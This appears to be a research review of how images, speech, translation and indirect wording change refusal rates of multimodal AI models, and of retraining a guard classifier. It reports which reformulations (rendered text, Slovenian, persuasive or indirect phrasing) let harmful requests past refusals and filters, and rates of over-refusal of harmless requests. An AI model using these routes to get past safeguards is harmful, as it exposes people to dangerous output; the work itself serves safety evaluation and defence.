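An attached image can change a model's behaviour even when the image is blank. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent requests to four models hosted on their companies' servers, with and without a plain white image. The text was identical both times, and the image was the same for every request, so it carried no information about any of them. The table gives the rates without and with the image, for 100 requests of each kind. The borderline requests sound risky but are harmless.

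| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests given harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

On three of the four models, the blank image raised refusals of borderline requests by 23 to 51 points and lowered harmful answers by 5 to 18 points. The 5-point fall could be due to chance, but the rises in refusals are far too large for that. The borderline requests in the table cover only deception and harassment, but when the researchers repeated the test with 30 requests from each of ten categories, the rises were slightly larger, at 35 to 52 points.

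This effect can hide part of a real gap. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests as plain text and 60% when a picture replaces the harmful words. The tester sees a fall of 20 points. Now suppose that the model refuses 90% when the plain text arrives with a blank image. The fall then has two parts:

R(text) − R(picture) = [R(text) − R(text + blank)] + [R(text + blank) − R(picture)]

80 − 60 = (80 − 90) + (90 − 60)

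The attachment raised refusals by 10 points, and everything else that changed lowered them by 30. The plain comparison would therefore show a fall of 20 points, only two-thirds of the effect of those other changes. If this also happens with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, their falls of 26 and 22 points on MM-SafetyBench underestimate that effect too, but nobody has reported the blank-image test for those two models.

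The attachment can also exaggerate a gap. The blank image raised the rate of harmful answers from 48% to 81% on the open model Pixtral-12B and from 37% to 76% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. A tester who assumes that attachments always make models more cautious would correct the LLaVA result in the wrong direction.

The models may be reacting to being told about an image, since a prompt with an attachment may also mention it. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model on which the blank image raised refusals of borderline requests by 28 to 32 points. They wrote a standing instruction that mentioned an image and was true whether or not the user had attached one. When they used this instruction both with and without the image, attaching the image raised refusals by 20 points, and no request changed from refused to answered. The mention alone raised refusals by 8 points, which could be chance.

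The other explanation the researchers tested is length, because a model converts an image into tokens and may refuse more when the input is longer. They padded the text with harmless filler until it used about as many tokens as the image. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of the original text requests and between 47% and 54% of the padded ones. With blank images of matching lengths, it refused between 73% and 86%. Longer input therefore can't explain the rise on this model.

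Neither control was run on the hosted models, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behaved differently. Its refusal rate hardly changed with the blank image, but rose from 14% to 40% under a standing instruction to disregard any attached file, with no file attached. A plain instruction to respond to the text of the request accounted for about 10 of those 26 points. Calling the file an "image" made no difference. MM-SafetyBench's questions refer to their pictures, so a tester needs to check each model for this effect of mentioning an attachment.

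A blank image may also be the wrong baseline for a picture that contains something. *The Uncontrolled Variable* compares a picture of a printed sentence about a mountain landscape with a blank picture of the same size. With the printed sentence, refusals of borderline requests were 28 points higher on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 points higher on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference was 1 point. A study that moves a request into rendered text should therefore use a picture of unrelated words as a baseline. Otherwise it may attribute to the request an effect that any printed sentence would have had.

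### The model may misread the picture

Typing a request almost guarantees that the model receives the right words. A drawing of the same thing may be ambiguous, and a model with poor image recognition may fail to identify it. Refusals then fall without an equal rise in harm, as they do when a model can't interpret a rare expression.

Models misread images often enough to matter. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes questions about what pictures show, in ordinary versions and versions with misleading text. On the ordinary versions, the best of 16 models scored 62.4% and the worst 30.5%. These questions are meant to be difficult, so the error rate for a clear picture of a single object is probably much lower.

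The open model Show-o is an extreme case. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each response from 0 to 3, where 0 is a refusal, 1 is a harmless answer, and 2 and 3 are harmful answers. When Show-o received an image and produced text, 0.0% of its answers were harmful and its average score was 1.00. It must have refused almost nothing, because refusals would have pulled the average below 1. Its answers were most likely harmless because it couldn't do what the requests asked.

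The remedy is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, what each picture shows, and then report refusals for the pictures it identified correctly. The tester should also report results for all pictures alongside these. The pictures that a model identifies may also be the ones that show the harm most openly, in which case leaving out the rest would make the model look safer than it is.

### When the answer is an image

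The output can also change from text to an image, and Lee and colleagues report that models are less safe when they produce images. They tested 15 models on 6,802 requests across seven tasks, four that produce an image and three that produce text. The table shows how often five of the models produced harmful content from a typed request.

| Model | Image from text | Text from text |
|---|---|---|
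| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 36.4% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 54.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 50.3% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 43.1% |

Twelve of the 15 models were tested on both text and image output. On typed requests, 11 of these 12 produced harmful images more often than harmful text. Across all seven tasks, however, Nexus-GEN, OmniGen2 and UniWorld-V1 had higher average failure rates for text than for images, so the paper's description of image tasks as "consistently more vulnerable" overstates the pattern.

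The image and text requests are also not matched in wording. Lee and colleagues wrote a description of each harmful result and adapted it to several tasks, which they call a shared-target design. But the image tasks use 781 of these descriptions and the text tasks use a separate set of 1,226, with different categories of harm. A request for a violent picture and one for illegal instructions differ in what they ask for, how explicit they are and what counts as a harmful answer. Comparing image outputs with text outputs therefore mixes the effects of these differences with the effect of modality.

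The two "Gemini 2.5" columns cover different models, because Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for images and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text. The safeguards also differ. GPT-5's text refusals usually came from the model itself, while its image refusals came from the surrounding system. The higher failure rate for images could therefore come from a weaker filter around the model, in which case it would tell us little about how the model's refusals carry over from text to images.

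For the open models, the gap may have little to do with refusals. Lee and colleagues note that these models generally produce something whether or not the request is safe, and no open model's average score on any task was below 1. So their failure rates depend largely on how well they can make what the user asked for. A model that draws violence vividly but writes vague instructions would score worse on images than on text, even if its safety training were the same for both.

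The image tasks share targets, so their results can be compared, but the wording also changes between tasks. In the editing and composition tasks, Lee and colleagues made each part of the request look harmless by itself, so the text again leaves out the harmful words. GPT-5's failure rate rose from 26.4% with typed requests to 34.8% when it had to combine two pictures, which the indirect wording could explain. UniWorld-V1's fell from 59.6% to 28.5%, possibly because it is bad at combining pictures.

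A matched test of output would keep the request fixed and change only the form of the answer, as OpenAI did when it had image models write their answers inside a picture. This works only for requests whose answer can be written down. It doesn't work for a forbidden photograph, because a written description of the photograph is a different product and the operator's rules may allow it. The rare-expression experiment avoids this problem by asking for an image every time, so it can't show whether output modality matters.

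### Comparing pictures with matched text

*CSR-Bench* partly addresses the differences in the input. Its safety requests combine a picture and a question that each look harmless alone. Gemini wrote a text-only counterpart to each request by merging the picture and question into a single sentence with the same intent. As a harmless illustration, a photograph of feet with "how do I draw this?" might become "how do I draw a pair of bare feet?"

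Liu and colleagues report the difference for 13 models. On harmful requests, 12 did worse with the picture, and the average gap was 6.8 points. The average fall in the MM-SafetyBench comparison was much larger, at 31.6 points. The two studies used different requests and scoring, so the contrast is only suggestive, but we would expect it if less explicit questions cause much of the larger fall.

The text-only version doesn't isolate modality either. Gemini identified what was in the picture, connected it to the question and stated the result, so the model under test no longer had to. The merged sentence may also be more explicit than the original picture and question. Some of the 6.8 points could therefore come from wording or from misread pictures.

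*CSR-Bench* includes some harmless requests that sound risky until the picture makes their meaning clear, such as a violent phrase about a video game. All 13 models gave acceptable answers to these less often with the picture than with the merged sentence, by 8.1 points on average. If pictures just made models more permissive, the models would have answered more of these requests. Their worse results on both harmful and harmless requests suggest that it is harder for models to judge a request when they have to combine the picture and the question themselves.

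Several open models appear in more than one of these studies. For three of them, the table shows how many percentage points each result changed when a picture was present. In the middle columns, the picture was blank and the text stayed the same.

| Model | Refusals, MM-SafetyBench | Harmful answers, blank image | Borderline refusals, blank image | Safety score, *CSR-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
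| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −41 | +39 | −8 | −9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −32 | +3 | 0 | −9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | not tested | −1 | +28 to +32 | 0 |

For Qwen2.5-VL, the attachment made almost no difference, so it probably didn't cause the 32-point fall in refusals. More likely causes are the missing words, the vaguer question and the need to interpret the picture. For LLaVA-1.5, the blank image alone had an effect about as large as the model's fall on MM-SafetyBench. Since the wording was the same with and without the blank image, this suggests a real modality effect. Oddly, the effect was only 9 points in *CSR-Bench*. Differences in the requests or the scoring may explain this, and testing LLaVA on one set of requests in all these forms would settle the question.

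Qwen3-VL-8B has no measurable gap in *CSR-Bench*, possibly because two effects cancelled out. A blank image made this model refuse many more borderline requests, so the attached image could have made it more cautious while the indirect request got past some of its refusals. The missing gap therefore doesn't establish that the model's safety training works equally well on text and pictures. Sending the merged sentence with a blank image would show whether the effects cancelled out.

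Lingua-SafetyBench, a multilingual test set, divides requests into those whose risk comes mainly from the image and those whose risk comes mainly from the text. Both groups include an image, so the presence of an image can't explain a difference between them. Developers can use this split to see whether failures are concentrated in pictures or in writing. But the groups contain different requests, and one group may be more explicit or more serious than the other. Only a crossed benchmark, such as VISAFE-EVAL, can show how a model would have treated the same request in the other form.

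## Separating the effect of wording from the effect of modality

To measure how much of a drop in refusals comes from the wording and how much from the picture, a tester needs four refusal rates, one for each combination of wording and modality. In a crossed design, the tester gets them by sending every request in all four combinations. The rates below are invented, and "image" means that the model receives the words as a picture of text.

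| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 90% | 80% |
| Reworded | 50% | 30% |

A study that compares plain typed requests with reworded requests shown as pictures measures only the 90% and the 30%, a drop of 60 percentage points. Researchers can use the other two cells to split that drop into steps.

### Two routes through one drop

Suppose the tester changes the wording first and the modality second:

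R(plain, text) − R(reworded, image) = [R(plain, text) − R(reworded, text)] + [R(reworded, text) − R(reworded, image)]

90 − 30 = (90 − 50) + (50 − 30) = 40 + 20

By this route, wording accounts for 40 points and modality for 20. Changing the modality first is just as legitimate, and it gives a different answer:

R(plain, text) − R(reworded, image) = [R(plain, text) − R(plain, image)] + [R(plain, image) − R(reworded, image)]

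90 − 30 = (90 − 80) + (80 − 30) = 10 + 50

Now modality accounts for only 10 points, but both calculations are correct. Rewording alone lowers refusals by 40 points and the picture alone lowers them by 10, for a sum of 50, but doing both lowers them by 60. The extra 10 points are the interaction, the part of the drop that appears only when both things change. Each calculation counts the interaction as part of the effect of whichever change comes second.

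Modality therefore accounts for a third of the drop by one route and a sixth by the other. Averaging the two routes gives 15 points for modality and 45 for wording, but the average is just a convention for dividing the interaction and adds no information about the model, so it is better to report all four rates.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. A 90% refusal rate means nine refusals for every acceptance, or odds of 9. Rewording lowers the odds of refusal from 9.0 to 1.0 in text and from 4.0 to about 0.43 in images. It divides them by about nine in both cases, so the 10-point interaction almost disappears. If a paper argues that pictures make a model more sensitive to wording, readers should check that the interaction also appears in the odds.

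An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the errors of four rates instead of two. If each cell had its own independent sample of 300 requests, the standard error of the interaction would be about 4.9 points, compared with 2.9 for the 10-point difference between plain text and plain images. Sending the same requests through all four cells usually reduces both standard errors.

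### A crossed comparison with seven languages

Derner and Batistič (2025) ran such a comparison in *Beyond Words*. They took harmful requests from a public collection, translated them from English into six other languages, and sent each version to three models, both as typed text and as an image. Each image showed only the request, in black letters on a white background, and was sent without any typed text. Translation changes all the words but is meant to preserve the request, so differences in language stand in for differences in wording. The table shows refusal rates in percent, first for typed text and then for images.

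| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87 → 81 | 74 → 84 | 87 → 86 |
| Spanish | 84 → 73 | 85 → 79 | 90 → 88 |
| French | 80 → 68 | 82 → 76 | 87 → 82 |
| German | 79 → 61 | 79 → 82 | 84 → 80 |
| Valencian | 83 → 51 | 85 → 77 | 82 → 70 |
| Czech | 81 → 67 | 80 → 61 | 86 → 62 |
| Slovenian | 79 → 54 | 73 → 53 | 75 → 52 |

Refusals fell in 19 of the 21 pairs, and Derner and Batistič conclude that rendering a request as an image weakens safeguards. In English, though, the average refusal rate across the three models rose by one point, because Llama 4 Scout refused 10 points more often when the request was in an image. A tester who worked only in English would have found no general modality effect. In Slovenian, switching from text to image lowered each model's refusal rate by 20 to 25 points.

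For GPT-4.1 mini, switching from typed English to rendered Slovenian lowers refusals from 87% to 54%, a drop of 33 points. Translation alone lowers them by 8 points and rendering alone by 6, so the interaction accounts for the other 19, more than half of the drop. The interaction is about 2.7 standard errors from zero even assuming only 140 distinct requests (the study drew three samples of 140, which may overlap), and it is also present on the odds scale. For Llama 4 Scout, the change in modality accounts for 20 of the 21 points lost if the language changes first, but it raises refusals by 10 points if the modality changes first.

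Misreading can't be the main reason for the Slovenian result, because most of the lost refusals became harmful answers. Harmful answers rose from 2% to 21% for GPT-4.1 mini, from 5% to 22% for Llama 4 Scout and from 9% to 29% for Qwen2-VL. This is some of the better evidence that modality can matter when the words stay the same. But the study had no control picture, so some of the effect could come from receiving any image, as with the blank images that changed refusals in other models. The translations also came from software, and only some of them were checked.

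### Ten models, three queries and eight images

VISAFE-EVAL applies a crossed design to scenes as well as words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built it from 472 harmful requests and ran it on ten models that read text and images, as reported in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* The typed query was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a fixed neutral question about the activity in the image. They paired each type of query with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a scene related to the harmful request, and the request rendered as text in three styles. That makes 24 combinations and about 11,300 inputs per model.

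The table gives refusal rates in percent for six of the ten models. "Rendered" is the standard style of rendered text.

| Model | Harmful query, no image | Harmful query, blank | Harmful query, harmful scene | Neutral query, harmful scene | Neutral query, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
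| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |

The results for InternVL3.5-8B are the easiest to interpret. Adding an image of a harmful scene to the typed harmful query hardly changes the refusal rate (92.3% to 91.5%). Replacing the harmful query with the neutral one, while keeping the scene, lowers the rate by 34 points, to 57.8%. Then replacing the scene with an image of the harmful words, while keeping the neutral query, raises it to 89.2%.

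For this model, refusals depend on whether the harmful words are present and hardly at all on whether they are typed or shown in a picture. When the typed query was neutral, all ten models refused rendered text more often than scenes, by 22 points on average. Li and colleagues suggest that the models read the words in the picture, and that these words trigger refusals the models learned from text.

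The pattern isn't proof, because the request may be less clear in a scene than in words. A sentence can name an act, a target and a purpose, while a scene may show only some people and a few objects. If the model sees a harmless activity and explains how to do it, it has failed to recognise the request, and its safety training may still handle pictures well. The scoring doesn't identify these cases, because the published instructions give the judge a query and an answer and allow only "refuse" or "comply", even when the answer is about a harmless activity.

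Wording alone also can't explain one result for InternVL3.5-8B. When the model received the harmful request both typed and rendered as an image, it refused 81.8% of the time, about 10 percentage points less than for the typed request alone. Adding a blank image had almost no effect, so the drop must have come from the rendered text, even though it only repeated the typed request.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of the typed requests alone and 76.9% of the same requests with a harmful scene added. With a harmless photograph, it refused 90.9%, so the drop came from the content of the scene rather than the presence of an image. In about half of the cases that changed from refusal to compliance, the model mentioned the image before it complied. The scene therefore weakened refusals with the wording held fixed, but it also added information, and a scene that makes the activity look ordinary could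 lower refusals for the same reason a mild sentence would.

In Qwen3-VL-2B, every kind of image made the model refuse the typed request more often, so an attached picture made it more cautious.

The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B received the same scenes. The standard version refused 93.4% of them with the neutral query, and the version that reasons before answering refused 50.8%. Ambiguity in the scenes can't fully explain the lower figure, because they were clear enough for the standard version to refuse nearly all of them. It may still have contributed, since the reasoning version could have settled on a harmless interpretation.

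The figures in the "no image" column are probably a little too high because of how Li and colleagues selected the requests. From 992 candidates, they kept only the 472 that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. This kept requests that models refuse only as typed text and dropped those they refuse only in pictures. The comparison between scenes and rendered text doesn't have this problem, because neither format was used to select requests.

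### A scene has no wording to hold fixed

A tester can fill all four cells of the crossed design with rendered text, but not with a scene. If a user uploads a photograph of feet and types "draw this", the content of the request is in the photograph, so there are no words for feet that the tester could keep while changing the modality. VISAFE-EVAL includes the neutral query with no image, but that query refers to something that isn't there and makes no harmful request.

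The tester could fill the empty cell with a caption, but the measured modality effect would depend on the caption's wording. "Bare feet on sand", "a woman without shoes" and "a day at the beach" could all describe the same photograph. If the model refuses 80%, 60% and 20% of requests with these captions, respectively, and 50% with the photograph, the modality effect is 30 points, 10 points or −30 points. The right figure comes from the caption that is as explicit as the photograph, but the experiment can't determine which one that is. The tester could write captions at several levels of explicitness and have people judge which comes closest to each picture. This would at least show how much the choice of caption matters.

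Each of the available comparisons keeps one thing the same and leaves another open.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed and rendered text | The words | Text to image | The model may misread the picture, or react to any picture of text |
| Typed and spoken words | The words | Text to speech | A voice adds age, sex, accent and mood |
| Scene and caption | The content, roughly | Image to text | The writer decides how explicit the caption is |
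| One image with two questions | The image | The wording | The blunter question may add information |

VISAFE-EVAL's rendered-text cell pairs the rendered harmful words with a neutral query, but the typed request has no such query, so the two inputs differ in more than modality. Adding a typed version with the neutral query above the harmful words would remove the extra difference and make the rendered-text cell easier to interpret.

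### The same words spoken aloud

Speech offers a second way to change the modality while keeping the words the same, and the largest matched test found little difference in refusals. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prepared harmful requests in English and Chinese as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied voices and background sounds. They report that models refused about as often in speech as in text. However, models were often less fair and less careful with secrets such as account numbers when the request was spoken.

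*RedVox* (2026) found that speech was the most vulnerable setting, with 10% to 44% of responses rated controversial or unsafe. The presence of audio, rather than the spoken words, may be part of the reason. Attaching silence or noise to an unchanged typed request raised harmful responses by up to 20% for the open model Voxtral, and a blank image had a similar effect on some models that read pictures. A speech study therefore needs a control that pairs the typed request with a silent recording.

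The two studies also measure different things. Models could refuse as often in speech as in text and still give more harmful answers to the requests they don't refuse. *RedVox* also found its steady rise from text to audio to speech mainly in open models. A study that reported both refusals and harmful compliance for the same models would show whether the results conflict.

Speech also adds a speaker, whose voice can affect refusals. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, and it varies the voice while keeping the words and the background the same. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of requests in male voices and 41.8% in female ones. Faster speech raised refusals for Gemini 2.5 and lowered them for MiMo-V2-Omni. The 8-point difference between voices is as large as some modality effects, so researchers who test with a single synthetic voice could easily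 mistake one for the other. Using several voices and reporting the spread in refusal rates across them would guard against this.

Mixing modalities during a conversation doesn't seem to help an attacker much either. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) delivered text in typed, rendered, spoken or video form and found no reliable rise in harmful compliance in any of 24 comparisons.

### When the risk is in the voice

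*VoxSafeBench* also has a counterpart to the caption. In one set of tests, the words are harmless and the risk comes from how they sound, such as when a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. The written version adds the sentence "The speaker is a child". The best models responded appropriately to the written cue but often gave the child ordinary instructions when the only cue was the child's voice.

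This may not be a pure modality effect, because a written cue is more explicit than a voice. The sentence states a fact that the model would otherwise have to notice and then treat as important. To check whether the models could hear the cue, the researchers asked them directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult, and the best models usually answered correctly. They also began every test with a reminder that the speaker's identity and background sounds might matter. Failure to hear the cue is therefore unlikely to be the main problem for those models.

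The check has the same weakness as asking a model whether a picture request is harmful, because a direct question draws the model's attention to the cue being tested. The reminder reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it doesn't mention children. A caption that only hinted at the speaker's age, for example by mentioning homework, would be a fairer comparison with the voice. If models missed that hint as often as they missed the voice, the cue's being implicit would explain more of the result than its modality.

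### One image with two questions

Keeping the image and changing only the typed question isolates wording more directly. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this with 300 pictures from MM-SafetyBench. For each picture, one question named the harmful activity, and the other referred to it only as the activity in the image.

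One experiment used pairs of inputs with the same picture but differently worded questions. It compared the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B on two axes, one for the tendency to refuse and one for other aspects of meaning. The inputs in each pair were close together on the meaning axis but clearly apart on the refusal axis, where the explicit question scored higher. Since both inputs included the same picture, the presence of an image can't explain the difference.

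This is good evidence that wording matters when an image is present, but it measures internal tendencies rather than refusal rates. Two inputs can also be close on one axis of meaning and differ in ways that axis doesn't capture. If the picture alone doesn't make the activity clear, the explicit question adds information as well as blunter wording. Limiting the comparison to pictures in which the model can identify the activity would reduce that problem.

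Xiao and colleagues open with a more striking contrast, in which a model gave safe responses 98.3% of the time when the harmful cues were in the text and 53.3% when they were in the image. That comparison changes wording and modality together, so it can't separate their effects. Another of their tables, which reports how often Qwen3-VL-8B failed on four parts of HoliSafe, looks like a complete crossed design. HoliSafe is a test set that sorts harmful requests by whether the text and the image are each unsafe on their own.

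| | Safe image | Unsafe image |
|---|---|---|
| Safe text | 56.7% | 92.5% |
| Unsafe text | 33.3% | 27.1% |

The four parts contain different requests, so the 65-point drop from 92.5 to 27.1 reflects how serious, clear and easy to answer those requests are, as well as the removal of the unsafe text. The parts can be labelled as rows and columns, but a crossed design also needs the same requests in every cell.

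In 37% of the 200 Qwen3-VL-8B failures they read, the answer ignored the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, the model responded to the risky part but didn't treat it as a reason for caution. Most of these failures therefore weren't simple misreadings, but the sample contains only failures, so it doesn't measure how often either kind occurs overall.

### The same confusion inside the models

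Li and colleagues also searched for the parts of each model that produce refusals. They use "neuron" to mean a single numerical feature at one point in the network. To test a neuron, they replaced its value on a harmful request with its average value on harmless ones, and checked whether this reduced the chance of a refusal more than the same change to randomly chosen neurons. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, the team ran the search three times, holding the neurons they had already found at their average values for harmless requests.

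With typed harmful requests, the search found between 48 and 130 safety neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. With harmful pictures and the neutral query, it found between zero and nine. The researchers then switched off each group of neurons and ran VISAFE-EVAL again. The table shows the average change in refusals, in percentage points.

| Neurons switched off | Harmful query | Neutral query, harmful scene |
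|---|---|---|
| Found with typed requests | −43 | −20 |
| Found with pictures | about 1 either way | +5 |

Switching off the neurons found with typed requests also lowered refusals of scenes by almost a third. So models use some of the same neurons to refuse both, and the refusals they learned from text extend to images. Switching off the neurons found with pictures had a large effect on refusals of similar pictures but no consistent effect on refusals of others. Li and colleagues conclude that safety for text depends on a few neurons, while safety for images is spread widely through the model.

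The two neuron searches, like many of the behavioural comparisons, differed in explicitness as well as modality, because the typed requests stated their aims openly and the pictures came with a vague question. A third search, using indirect requests typed as text, would help separate the two effects. If it also found only a handful of neurons, indirect wording would be the likelier reason that the image search found so few. If it found the same 48 to 130 neurons as the explicit requests, the case for a difference between text and images would be much stronger.

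Some of the neurons also control how a model phrases its refusals more than whether it refuses. When the request was typed, switching off the text neurons in the two Qwen3.5 models mostly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", but the judge still counted most of the answers as refusals.

Li and colleagues also analysed directions in the activations instead of single neurons. They report that about five directions capture text safety while at least 50 are needed for visual safety, but this overstates how compact text safety is. Removing the five text directions from the four Qwen models they analysed lowered refusals by only 2 to 7 points, so most refusals of typed requests must depend on something else.

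### What would decide the rare-expression result

The feet experiment's design is also incomplete. Refusal rates were 89% for one wording and 24% for the other, but every model learned the rare expression from pictures and every request asked for a picture, so either the cross-modal explanation or the wording explanation could account for the drop. The table lists four conditions that the experiment lacks. The table's predictions are inferences from the two explanations, and no one, including Aerni and colleagues, has tested them on this phrase.

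| Missing condition | Prediction of the cross-modal explanation | Prediction of the wording explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same phrase, but the user asks for a written answer | Few refusals, and answers that aren't about feet | Few refusals, and answers about feet if the model knows the phrase |
| The model learns the phrase from text instead of pictures | Refusals nearly as common as for "feet" | Refusals stay low |
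| A synonym that the model already knows, left out of refusal training | Refusals nearly as common as for "feet" | Refusals well below those for "feet" |
| A question about what the phrase means | The model can't say "feet" | No firm prediction |

If the tester asks for written answers, the refusal rate alone can't separate the two explanations, because both predict that the phrase gets past the refusals. The tester has to read the answers as well. The tester also has to confirm that the model refuses written requests about "feet" at all, because the refusal training used only requests for pictures.

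Teaching the phrase through text is the most direct test. It completes a crossed design whose two factors are the wording and whether the model learned the phrase through text or pictures. Suppose, with invented rates, that models taught through text refuse "feet" 88% of the time and the phrase 80% of the time. The drop is then 8 points, compared with 65 for models taught through pictures. The difference between these drops, 57 points, is the interaction expected if the cross-modal explanation is right. If the text-taught models instead refuse the phrase only 25% of the time, their drop is 63 points, and the form of teaching has made almost no difference.

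That second outcome would need checking before being attributed to wording, because the two-hop curse (the failure to combine separately learned facts) could also let the phrase through. Asking the model what the phrase means would at least show whether it had learned its meaning.

The tester could avoid teaching the model anything new by using a familiar synonym, such as the slang word "tootsies", after confirming that the model can define it and draw what it refers to, and that it appears nowhere in the 110 refusal examples. If the model also refuses requests that use the synonym, it learned more than a list of names from the training, and the failure on the rare expression needs some other explanation. If it doesn't refuse them, refusals can drop without any gap between text and images. The experiment would need several synonyms, because a single one might happen to resemble a word from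 the training.

If the researchers kept the three original models, the easiest test could be to ask them what the phrase means. If the cross-modal explanation is right, the one model that often refused the phrase should be able to answer "feet", and the two that never refused it should not. It would be best to ask both before and after the refusal training, since a model trained to refuse requests for feet might avoid the word in its answers.

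Any test that involves new training needs more than three models. The original three models' refusal rates for the phrase have a standard deviation of about 42 percentage points. If text-taught models varied as much, the difference between the two teaching methods would have a standard error of about 19 points with ten training runs per method. That would be enough to detect a difference of 50 or 60 points, but detecting a difference of 20 would require many more runs.

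## Repairing a filter and checking the repair

The four refusal rates from a crossed design can also help an operator choose what to repair. Suppose a chatbot refuses requests for "feet" but accepts "pedal extremities", whether the words are typed or shown in a picture. This is a wording effect, so the operator needs training or checks that don't depend on particular words. Adding the new phrase to a blocklist fixes only that phrase. If the chatbot refuses both wordings when typed but accepts both in a picture, it needs safety training or a filter for pictures. If rewording and using a picture each lower refusals, a check on the finished answer or image is the better repair, because it examines the same result however the request was worded or sent.

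### Training a guard on ladders

Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, one of the guard classifiers that missed many indirect requests, to try to repair it. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a small set of new examples. Karne used 450 of the 647 ladders for training and kept the other 197 for testing, so no version of a test request appeared in the training data. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard again flagged 1% of the same 10,000 harmless prompts.

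The table shows what the guard caught and what it wrongly flagged. "Indirect requests" are the 105 test requests that Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly. "Other harmful sets" is the average over 24 sets that the guard had not seen, 21 of them from *SORRY-Bench*. The last two columns are false positive rates, first on 2,000 ordinary harmless prompts reworded indirectly, then on harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words.

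| Training data | Indirect requests caught | Other harmful sets caught | Indirect harmless flagged | XSTest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 44% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 46% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful ladders | 98% | 64% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless ladders | 89% | 55% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| Both ladders and OR-Bench prompts | 91% | 44% | about 2% | 8.3% |
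| Both ladders, harm-word ladder, distillation | 88% | 52% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Training the filter on the harmful requests in their original wording raised the share of indirect requests it caught from 24% to 42%, while training it on the same requests written as ladders raised the share to 98%. Karne repeated each original three times to match the number of ladder examples, so the extra gain came from the variety of wording, not the amount of data.

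The ladders made the guard worse on harmless text. It flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, but only 0.7% of the same prompts as people originally wrote them. All the deliberately indirect examples in its training data were harmful, so it had apparently learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm.

Karne corrected this by rewriting 450 ordinary prompts at the same three levels of explicitness to create a harmless ladder. For example, "Suggest a recipe for leftover rice" might become "I wonder what people do with rice from the night before". With both ladders in the training data, indirect wording no longer predicted the label. The guard flagged 1.1% of indirect harmless prompts and still caught 89% of indirect harmful ones.

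### Why hard negatives undid the gains

The guard trained on both ladders flagged 9.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 0.4%. Training on the original wording had raised the rate even more, so the ladders didn't cause the increase. The harmful examples contained words like "kill" and the harmless ones mostly didn't, so the guard learned to treat those words as evidence of harm.

A common remedy is to add hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, which lowered the XSTest rate by only about one point. The share of requests caught in the other harmful sets fell from 55% to 44%, back to its starting level. For requests that use persuasion, such as claims of authority, the share caught fell from 36% to 3.5%, below the original guard's 8%.

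According to Karne, the guard learned to excuse the style of persuasive requests because OR-Bench's indirect prompts read much like them but are all labeled "safe". Longer training can't be the cause. The extra data did double the number of training steps, but the final recipe in the table used just as many without the same loss.

The test on new ladders would not have revealed this damage, because the guard caught 89% of those requests before Karne added the hard negatives and 91% after. The guard had learned from harmful ladders in its training data that requests in that style can be harmful, but it had no such examples for persuasion. When Karne added the hard negatives without any ladders, the guard caught only 3.5% of the indirect requests and none of the persuasive ones.

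### What the final recipe trades away

Adding the harmless ladder to the harmful one already had a price. The share of indirect requests caught fell from 98% to 89%, and the share of persuasive requests caught fell from 58% to 36%. The last row of the table adds two things to reduce the remaining false positives. One is a second harmless ladder, made from 450 safe requests that contain harm words. The other is distillation, a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless examples:

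loss on a harmless example = −log p(safe) + w × KL(new guard ‖ original guard)

The first term rewards the correct label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new guard's verdict probabilities have moved from the original guard's. w is the weight on this penalty, and values from 0.3 to 10 gave similar results.

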